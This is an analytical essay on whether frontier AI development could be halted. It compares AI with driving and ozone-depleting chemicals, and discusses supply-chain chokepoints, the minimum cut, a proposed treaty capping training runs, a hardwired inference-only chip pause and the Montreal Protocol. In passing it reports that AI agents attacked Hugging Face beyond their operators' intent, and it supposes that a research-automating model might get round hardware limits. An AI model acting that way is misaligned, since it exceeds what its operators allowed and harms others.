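# Halting a technology: how the number of actors and the concentration of supply affect feasibility

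## What halting a technology requires and how to count the actors

Governments, firms and scientists have tried to stop or slow activities they judged harmful. Examples include greenhouse gas emissions, the manufacture of chemicals that thin the ozone layer, the trade in illegal drugs, the sale of leaded petrol, the spread of nuclear technology and, most recently, the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The number of actors involved varies widely. The world had one registered car for every 6.9 people in 2025, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Vehicle Use Indicators, World, 1950-2025*, and the fleet passed one billion cars in 2017, so there are probably at least a billion drivers. Only a few firms train the most capable AI models, using chips from a few factories.

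Researchers disagree about whether driving would be very hard to stop and AI development much easier, partly because they count different things as actors.

### Halts, pauses and slowdowns

A halt stops an activity and is intended to last for years. A pause is a halt with an intended end, and a slowdown lowers the rate of an activity without stopping it. Writers on AI often use these words loosely. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing" to cover a general fall in the pace of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer projects, and a stop to whole categories of work until researchers have strong confidence in their safety. Only the last is a halt, and Grace adds that it might be permanent for systems that turned out to be intrinsically unsafe. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a long global moratorium from measures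 that only delay advanced AI. The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block only training runs above an agreed size.

The intended length of a halt affects how many people it has to bind. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips, because better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. A short pause might bind only the owners of large data centres, while a long halt would also bind researchers. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks that a slowdown needs largely the same monitoring as a halt.

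### How firms make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, of which only compute is physical. Two developers cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

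Training creates a model. A computer processes vast amounts of text or other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs.

Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Sastry and colleagues note that inference for all users combined took up most of the world's AI compute by 2024. A single copy of a frontier model, however, can run on only a few GPUs. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and a person who owns a few suitable chips can run such an open-weight model without anyone's further permission.

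Very few fabs, the factories that make computer chips, can produce high-end AI chips. Those fabs also depend on outside suppliers, including the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the printing process for the most advanced chips. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines. Each is about the size of a bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book in favour of a halt. Lin reports in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that most of the machines go to three chipmakers: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

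### Four ways of counting

The actor count is the number of separate decision-makers who must participate in a halt. For a given technology, this number depends on which groups the halt applies to.

One way to count the actors is to count those who carry on the activity, such as drivers in the case of driving. For frontier AI, Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations in the tens in early 2024. The count depends heavily on the unit. If Anyone Builds It counts people instead, and estimates that hundreds or low thousands have the skills to improve AI algorithms. It also notes that other definitions give much higher figures, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Users are a separate group. Most people do not own racks of AI chips and would hardly feel a ban on developing new models, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, whereas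 nearly everyone would feel a ban on driving.

One can also count the suppliers on whom the activity depends. Drivers need cars and fuel, and far fewer firms sell these than there are drivers. But suppliers usually serve other customers too, so cutting off supply would affect them as well. The International Energy Agency estimates that passenger cars account for about a quarter of the world's oil consumption, so a government that stopped driving by stopping oil would also stop everything that uses the other three quarters. The problem is milder for chips. Some of the equipment that makes AI chips also makes chips for mobile phones, but *If Anyone Builds It* describes the two kinds as different enough for inspectors to allow one and forbid the other.

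Governments with authority over the operators or the suppliers form a third group. There can be fewer governments than firms, since one government may have jurisdiction over many firms. But a halt can also require more governments than it first appears. The Dutch firm ASML shares the market for an older type of lithography machine with the Japanese firm Nikon, so cutting off the supply of those machines requires both the Dutch and the Japanese governments. Barnett writes that a halt to frontier AI might rest on an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. Barnett adds that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer states sided with either power.

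The last group to count is the actors who could start again after a halt. Their number determines how long the halt lasts, and it can be far larger than the number who had to agree to it. For example, anyone who keeps a car in a garage can resume driving as soon as fuel is available. In AI, this group consists of those who have enough chips and know the methods, or who have a copy of a finished model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary portable hard drive. Barnett describes proving to another state that no copies remain as an unsolved problem.

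The group also grows over time. Barnett summarises estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, if research continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years, a number that many more organisations could obtain.

### The minimum cut

When a product passes through several stages, the number of suppliers at each stage determines how many of them a halt must reach. Suppose that five firms mine a mineral, three firms refine it, and one firm turns the refined material into a device that the activity requires. Suppose also that each firm can serve every customer at the next stage and can expand if a rival closes. A government could end the activity by stopping all five miners, all three refiners or just the device maker. Stopping four miners and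 two refiners, six of the nine firms, would not be enough, because the remaining miner and refiner could take up the lost business.

The minimum cut is the smallest set of suppliers whose stopping would stop the whole activity. In a simple chain, its size is the number of suppliers at the stage with the fewest. For example, if a chain has three stages with 5, 3 and 1 suppliers, the minimum cut is one supplier.

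If a second firm begins to make the device, the minimum cut rises from one to two. The original device maker could previously end the activity by withdrawing, but now its competitor can expand and take over its customers. Economists use the term "leakage" for the share of a cut in supply that outside suppliers replace. A third device maker would raise the minimum cut to three. A fourth would leave it at three, because a government could stop the three refiners instead, and a hundred new miners would not change it at any point. If Anyone Builds It's *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* notes that only a few manufacturers made advanced AI chips in 2025, but that companies were trying to open more chip factories, much like the second device maker here.

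The idea comes from the mathematics of networks. In the mid-1950s T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, researchers for the US Air Force, wrote a classified report on the railways linking the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. They represented the network as a graph with 44 vertices, according to the lecture notes *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts*. The mathematicians Ford and Fulkerson cited the report as a motivation for their work on maximum flows, according to a historical review by Schrijver. The central theorem of that work states that the largest flow a network can carry from a source to a destination equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate the two. The theorem covers networks with branches and detours, where counting firms stage by stage can mislead because a cut has to close the detours as well.

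AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical AI industry in which one company makes the chips, another makes the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains the basic models and a fifth refines them for use. Any of the five could slow the industry down, since the others would have no competitor to turn to. AI Impacts doubts that any one of them could stop it completely, because AI can progress in more than one way. The minimum cut doesn't reflect how many companies are in a position to act. If one company bought all five stages, that number would fall from five to one, but the minimum cut would still be one.

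Research on supply chains supports the basic logic, although most of it is about keeping production going. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) proves a "weakest link" result for a model economy in which a small shock is enough to make production of some critical products fail. Every product that uses them, directly or indirectly, then fails as well. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (Hur, Jang and colleagues, 2026) models a chain in which each firm's output is limited by the least productive firm up to that point. If every firm's capacity varies at random between 0 and 1, a chain of N firms with no stocks delivers 1/(N + 1) on average, which is a half for one firm and a quarter for three. When a firm can draw the same input from several suppliers, their deliveries add up, and the network can sustain more demand even if average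 capacity stays the same. Manufacturers therefore add substitute suppliers and hold stocks, and both precautions make a halt harder.

### Replacement time and existing stock

Suppliers form a chokepoint only if they are few and hard to replace within the period the halt is meant to last. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026), a study of the car industry, found that a supplier's number of customers predicts the damage from its failure better than other standard network measures do. But whether those customers fail depends on how easily they can find a substitute for the product, and adding this information gave the largest improvement in identifying the most damaging suppliers.

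Some dominant suppliers in the chip industry would be easier to replace than others. Lin uses data from about 2021 in which Japanese firms held 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move silicon discs around a chip factory. These machines are relatively simple, and firms in five other places also made them, so a buyer cut off from Japan would probably find another source before long. Lin makes a similar point about chip design software. American firms dominated that market, but software is easier to transfer than heavy equipment, and many other countries design chips. EUV machines would be harder to replace because they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *If Anyone Builds It* forecasts that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain around them. That forecast comes from supporters of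 a halt. A substitute could also be useful without being as good as the original. Sastry and colleagues mention the view that other printing methods could produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently.

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on how long it would take to replace compared with the length of the halt. A supplier that others could replace in two years is a chokepoint for a six-month pause but not for a twenty-year halt, for which the minimum cut has to include firms that do not yet exist.

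Cutting off new supply also leaves the existing stock in use. Car makers build 60 to 70 million cars a year, at most about one for every fifteen already registered. If every car factory closed tomorrow, traffic a year later would look much the same. Frontier AI has several such stocks, each used to make the next. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, fabs would continue to print chips on the machines they already have. If the fabs closed too, data centres would continue to train models on the chips already installed, and the models already trained would continue to run. Halting supply further up this chain takes longer to work, but it usually means stopping fewer suppliers.

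A cut in new chips would therefore at first slow AI development. Sastry and colleagues present data in which training compute for notable models doubled about every six months, and developers could not keep up that rate for long with a fixed number of chips. To halt development, governments would also have to deal with the existing chips. Barnett considers this much harder than tracking new production, although most of the world's AI computing power currently sits in relatively few large data centres. His plan would move large clusters of chips into monitored sites and direct all new chips there. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes getting rid of both the advanced chips and the factories that make them.

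### Three positions

Writers disagree about how much the number of actors and the concentration of supply matter. Some think that having few actors and concentrated supply makes a halt to frontier AI feasible. *If Anyone Builds It* maintains that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple and would require watching only a small number of key suppliers. Others give more weight to incentives. Grace observes that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it. By the same reasoning, two rivals may fail to stop an activity from which each expects to gain. A third view is that a single holdout, meaning an actor that continues while the others stop, can defeat a halt, and that the control needed to prevent holdouts is too harmful. Supporters of a halt agree that a single holdout can defeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature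 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, starts from the premise that anyone who built an AI far beyond human ability, anywhere, would threaten everyone, and concludes that enforcement must be global. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, another LessWrong post, objects that whoever controlled the world's compute could use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. The three views differ on whether small groups reach and keep agreements more easily than large ones, what happened when governments cut off concentrated inputs in the past, how long the suppliers of AI chips will remain hard to replace, and whether the main parties in AI would want to stop and could verify that the others had done so.

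## The case that few actors and a narrow supply chain make a halt feasible

The idea of slowing AI by controlling chip factories, or fabs, is older than the current AI industry. In 2012 the independent writer Gwern Branwen published an online essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, about how governments might delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. (Moore's law is the trend by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Branwen reasoned that brain emulation would need enormous computing power, which only further generations of chips and more advanced fabs could provide. Such fabs are expensive, and they would be hard for terrorists to attack but not for states. Branwen concluded that states could delay brain emulation by regulating fabs worldwide.

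Many proposals to halt frontier AI now apply the same reasoning to training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about an AI pause, reports that participants disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would do any good. They came closer to agreeing that the method would be for governments to monitor high-performance chips at home and stop exporting them to countries that refused to take part.

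### Why supporters focus on chips

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips out of someone's hands, which it cannot do with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they work. And the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues were writing about AI governance in general, but supporters of a halt rely on the same four properties. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists compute as quantifiable and concentrated, though the term "concentrated" there refers to how few companies own enough computing power, not how few supply it.

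A halt needs these properties together. If inspectors could count every chip but anyone could make more, an evader would build a private stock. If only one firm made chips but nobody could find those already sold, their owners could continue training for years.

Detectability is the most disputed property. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called in June 2026 for a way to slow or pause AI work collectively. But it warned in its blog post that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The company's reasons were that the inputs have many other uses and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead.

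Supporters reply that an evader would have to cheat on an enormous scale. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model, at a site larger than Central Park. He compared hiding such a project to stealing the Louvre's "entire Renaissance collection". This argument applies only to training runs near or beyond the current frontier. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a paper that compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI treaty, suggests that under every policy, there may be a size below which training runs are too small to catch. If so, a halt remains enforceable for as long as dangerous models need runs above that size.

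### The agreement with a cap on training

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Barnett and three other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The MIRI researchers propose that the United States and China begin by forming a coalition and an executive council to run it. They chose these two because most frontier development happens there and because they expect the pair to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within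 a couple of years. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly, although other states with particular leverage over AI could join it.

The coalition would then limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during training. Developers could carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and the coalition would monitor the run. Larger runs would be illegal. The 10²⁴ cap is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. The MIRI researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and training methods keep improving.

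To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect people with ordinary computers. It would also make large secret training runs very slow. An H100 can perform roughly one to two thousand trillion operations a second, depending on the numerical precision. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

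The narrow supply chain helps most with tracking newly made chips. Only a few fabs make them, so the coalition could follow each chip from the fab to a monitored site. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones. At first they would need physical access to the chips. Later, devices built into the chips might do some of the checking and allow a wider range of uses with fewer visits.

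The agreement would also restrict research, because otherwise developers could make better models within the cap. The MIRI researchers say this is normally a bad idea but necessary here. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is more than *If Anyone Builds It* estimates but still a tiny part of the world's software workforce. The rules would allow work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved training methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

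Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them began working towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The agreement has no fixed end. The MIRI researchers expect it might last for decades, until scientists have a record of solving AI control problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

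The plan depends on better AI continuing to need large numbers of chips. The MIRI researchers already see early signs of change in models that improve by using more compute when answering. The plan also assumes that nobody has yet trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. If someone had, the coalition would have to control inference as well, and a model that could automate AI research might find ways round the limits on hardware, so the MIRI researchers want a halt before such models exist. They also think it unlikely that any government already has a large secret AI facility, but expect this to become less certain as governments recognise the strategic value of AI.

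Other plans would halt later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes "Plan A" by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and allows training only in audited chip clusters. The later date would give the two governments more time to build trust and inspection systems, but by then they would be guarding the kind of models that the MIRI researchers want to prevent.

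### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in an opinion piece that ran in newspapers including Mint. The hardwired pause would gradually replace powerful chips with ones that cannot practically be used to train new models, whereas the MIRI agreement relies on inspectors to make sure that powerful chips are not used for that purpose.

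A manufacturer can design a chip that runs finished models quickly but can barely train new ones, because training, unlike inference, requires a chip to work out how to adjust each parameter and then store the new values. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that such a chip could also block any model that had not passed a safety standard. The chip would be equally useless for training whether the developer was a person or another AI.

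Governments would first stop fabs from making chips that can train frontier models and have them make inference-only chips instead. While production built up, people would keep using the old chips, and governments would register nearly all of these and check that nobody was training with them. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones so that they could not be used to restart the race. Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Scientists who needed training-capable chips could use them in "scientific preserves", shared sites under international control where they would declare their work openly.

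The most restrictive kind of inference-only chip has a single model built into it. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas. The parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are permanently etched into its silicon. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central wrote about it. Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion parameters, so the HC1 shows that the design works for a small model but not that it would work for a frontier model.

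Such chips have had a limited market because developers replace their best models so often that a chip's model might be outdated within months. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove this problem, since the best approved model would stay the best for years. A pause that banned training chips would therefore make these chips more profitable.

Unlike a simple embargo, the hardwired pause would let fabs continue to make advanced chips, so governments would have to check what each production line made. The fabs would also keep the machines and skilled staff needed to resume making training chips. The Mint article accepts that monitoring of chip production would have to be strict, and that a pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips. It adds that companies whose models won approval could become protected monopolies unless regulators stopped them from exploiting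 their position.

### Dismantling the supply chain

Some supporters of a halt would end the production of advanced AI chips altogether, as *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, calls hardware the only physical chokepoint. It argues that controlling how people use their chips is impractical because data centres, unlike fabs, are easy to hide.

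Fithian and the MIRI researchers, whose proposals are described above, believe that inspectors could find enough of the world's AI chips to prevent a large training run. The moratorium post disagrees and concludes that governments should stop the chips from being made. The claim that governments could stop production is easier to accept, because there are so few fabs. Whether inspectors could find a data centre depends on its size. Someone could hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, but a site with 100,000 chips would need about as much electricity as a small city.

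Dismantling the chips and their supply chain would also give other governments more time to respond to a violation. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that if monitored chips remain in place, a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. Without chips or a supply chain, it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. The researchers still chose the milder plan of monitoring chips because they considered it more politically realistic and wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They also think strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

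Closing the supply chain might not even require the consent of the United States or China. ASML's EUV machines depend on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, so either the Netherlands or Germany could stop the production of new ones. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the Dutch government already requires permits to export the machines. It adds that they have remote kill switches, intended mainly for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and that in some ways "the Pause button is already built". If the switches work as described, Europe could also disable machines that customers already own, which an embargo alone would leave running.

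Europe still could not remove the chips already in data centres, so developers could continue training for some time. The United States and China might also build their own replacements for the European equipment. When Nautilus raised this objection, Fithian agreed that they might, but he thought that neither could easily do so in secret if the other's intelligence services were watching, and that a country that did it openly "could at least be slowed down a lot". China has already tried to bring the whole chain within its borders. Fithian said it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He concluded that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing one with it. On this evidence, Europe alone could probably impose a slowdown, but a halt lasting many years would need the cooperation of at least the two largest AI powers.

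### Why AI might be easier to stop than emissions

Greenhouse gas emissions come from well over a billion vehicles, and from homes, farms, factories and power stations in every country. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that nearly all countries pledged cuts under the Paris Agreement, while the AI pause analysed in the same paper involves two countries. Emissions also lack several features of frontier AI that its would-be regulators rely on.

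Frontier training takes place at a few large sites. A regulator trying to stop it could reach much of the activity by starting with the biggest data centres, whereas one trying to stop driving would have to deal with mostly similar vehicles on every road. The sites also use so much electricity that the MIRI researchers include power consumption among the signs governments could use to find hidden ones.

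Fithian notes that AI chips are expensive business equipment, so companies keep records when they make, sell or depreciate them. A firm that buys $10 million worth of computers has a strong reason to tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. These records would be most useful for finding chips that companies bought before anyone had a reason to hide them. The tax deduction would not motivate a government with a secret military project to disclose its chips.

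The strongest part of the comparison is the point in *If Anyone Builds It* that a ban on new models, unlike restrictions on driving, would hardly affect ordinary users. Anyone who uses a chatbot at work could open the same one the next morning. Both the MIRI agreement and the hardwired pause would let people keep using existing models, and cheaper inference chips might make those models faster. A government could therefore stop AI development without asking the public to give up anything it already has, which is not true of most ways to cut emissions quickly.

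The public would still lose whatever later models might have done for medicine or other fields. The MIRI researchers accept this loss, and expect their agreement to hurt industry and financial markets and to end the American lead in AI. But much of the immediate loss would fall on developers, chipmakers and their investors. There are far fewer of them than drivers, although each has much more at stake.

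The comparison also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running. That was easier to assume when the MIRI researchers wrote in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in a way their operators had not intended. Nautilus says this was one of the incidents that set off a wave of warnings from AI insiders that September. If governments came to see current models as dangerous, they would have to restrict inference too. That would take away something hundreds of millions of people use, and make a halt to AI more like a ban on driving.

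### Governments that already want to stop

Both main proposals describe what governments could do if they wanted a halt. The MIRI researchers wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. For governments not ready for the full agreement, they propose a series of smaller steps, beginning with transparency measures.

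Holliday told Nautilus that the working paper on the hardwired pause examines only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can be confident the other is doing so. The authors do not assume that the two governments trust each other. The Mint article argues that such a pause could last because the two countries would deal with each other repeatedly. A government that cheated might gain in the short term, but if monitors caught it, the agreement would collapse and that government would lose the benefits of future restraint. The authors accept that leaders may lack the patience for this reasoning to work. Holliday suggested that political willingness was possibly the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change within months if AI caused enough disruption.

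*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a similar but more cautious view. Political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. Its author is more hopeful about rules within one country than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic about both.

One country could start a halt alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a temporary American pause in which the government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. This would need only the cooperation of firms under one government's jurisdiction, without new chips or a treaty. The paper presents the pause as a stopgap until better measures are ready. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a time and that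 this might interest China in joining, but the full ten years in his plan depend on both countries.

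## The case that incentives matter more than the number of actors

Each plan in the previous section depends on governments already wanting to stop. Some scholars of environmental treaties think this condition matters far more than the number of firms or countries involved. They think an activity ends when the main parties expect to gain by ending it. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that governments usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives until they gain by cooperating. He thinks most treaties fail to do this.

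The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a similar view in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He compares the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that thin the ozone layer, with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. By the time he wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, while many countries were far from their Kyoto targets.

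Both sides can cite the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Those who stress the number of actors point out that a few chemical companies made them, while Barrett and Sunstein emphasise what those companies and their governments stood to gain.

### A few makers and very many users

Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic, and later used them in air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

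The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of transporting them, so companies built plants close to their large markets. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* names eight producers around the world, including DuPont, that later agreed to share safety tests on a substitute. The eight did not include Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. A halt to production therefore had to cover at least nine companies and state-owned plants in the Soviet Union.

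There were far more users. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the ozone problem seems at first to have had many actors, because it involved states, companies and individuals all over the world.

After press coverage of the 1974 paper, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, without a treaty. Sunstein attributes this to how easily people could picture skin cancer and how little they lost by giving up a spray can. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent. In most of Europe, where the public was largely indifferent, governments imposed no such restrictions. Both continents had millions of consumers, so the number of consumers cannot explain the difference.

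### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont at first opposed regulation. A senior executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone was purely speculative, and a spokesman estimated that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. The company also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

The fall in aerosol sales left American producers with excess capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still on sale. In the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Scientists had lowered their forecasts of ozone loss from 10–15 to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further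 rules.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists began modeling the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone losses under almost every scenario. The company publicly supported international limits that September.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was also pursuing its commercial interests. It earned little from its two main CFCs and expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few competitors could match its research or invest the hundreds of millions of dollars that each substitute required. Refrigerator makers could bear the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs. But the substitutes would have a large market only if governments restricted CFCs around the world. In its position statement, DuPont cited trade and economic fairness among its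 reasons for wanting a worldwide limit. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a critical case study, reports that in 1987 the company told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Both positions make sense for a company that wanted the same rules to bind its foreign rivals.

In early March 1988, months after the treaty conference, DuPont still did not intend to stop making CFCs soon, and its chairman said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later the company called for a total phase-out, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, gave the turn of the century as the target date. DuPont was then selling $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

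Profit explains DuPont's 1986 shift better than its 1988 one, since the commercial case had hardly changed in the three weeks before the second. The company said it acted in 1988 because an international team had just reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3 per cent since 1969 over some populated parts of the United States and Europe. Three senators had also recently written to remind DuPont of its old pledge, but the company denied that the letter had influenced it.

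### What the treaty added

More than sixty countries attended the Montreal conference in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent, and the European Community had proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. The real cut was smaller because industrialised countries could produce an extra 15 per cent for export to developing countries. A campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* put the net reduction at 35 per cent. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end the production and use of CFCs by 2000.

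The Montreal Protocol began with 24 signatories, but 168 countries had ratified it by late 1999, according to *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999). Nearly two years after the Kyoto conference, the Kyoto Protocol had 16 ratifications, none from a significant emitter.

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange, Barrett attributes much of this success to the treaty's design. Parties may not trade ozone-depleting chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. A company that moved its factory to such a country would therefore lose its customers in the countries that had joined. Each party also limits its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. These rules reduced the leakage of production to countries outside the treaty, and the threat to enforce them was credible because the parties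 feared that leakage.

Developing countries received later deadlines, and under the 1990 amendments richer countries paid their "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of meeting the treaty's requirements. These payments had passed $2.5 billion by 2009. According to Barrett, they meant that a poor country lost nothing by joining, though it would lose something under the trade ban if it stayed out.

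India was planning to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the other parties promised to help pay for the transition. The article describes the protocol as self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing if no party gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett has also studied this condition in formal models.

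Barrett and Sunstein differ over how much the treaty itself contributed. Sunstein denies that ozone was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. He notes that the United States and many other countries made large cuts before the treaty required them. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. The American cuts fit Sunstein's account, since the United States had reasons to act before 1987. India's decision fits Barrett's because the treaty had to give India reasons to act.

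### The American figures for Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein's main evidence is a pair of cost-benefit estimates for the United States, one for the Montreal Protocol and one for the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal figures come from the EPA in the late 1980s. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net result |
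|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, US acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

*Billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.*

The EPA projected that without controls, ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165 and cause more than 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce these figures to 200,000 deaths and two million cataracts. How much such distant benefits are worth today depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of later gains, and the EPA chose a low one.

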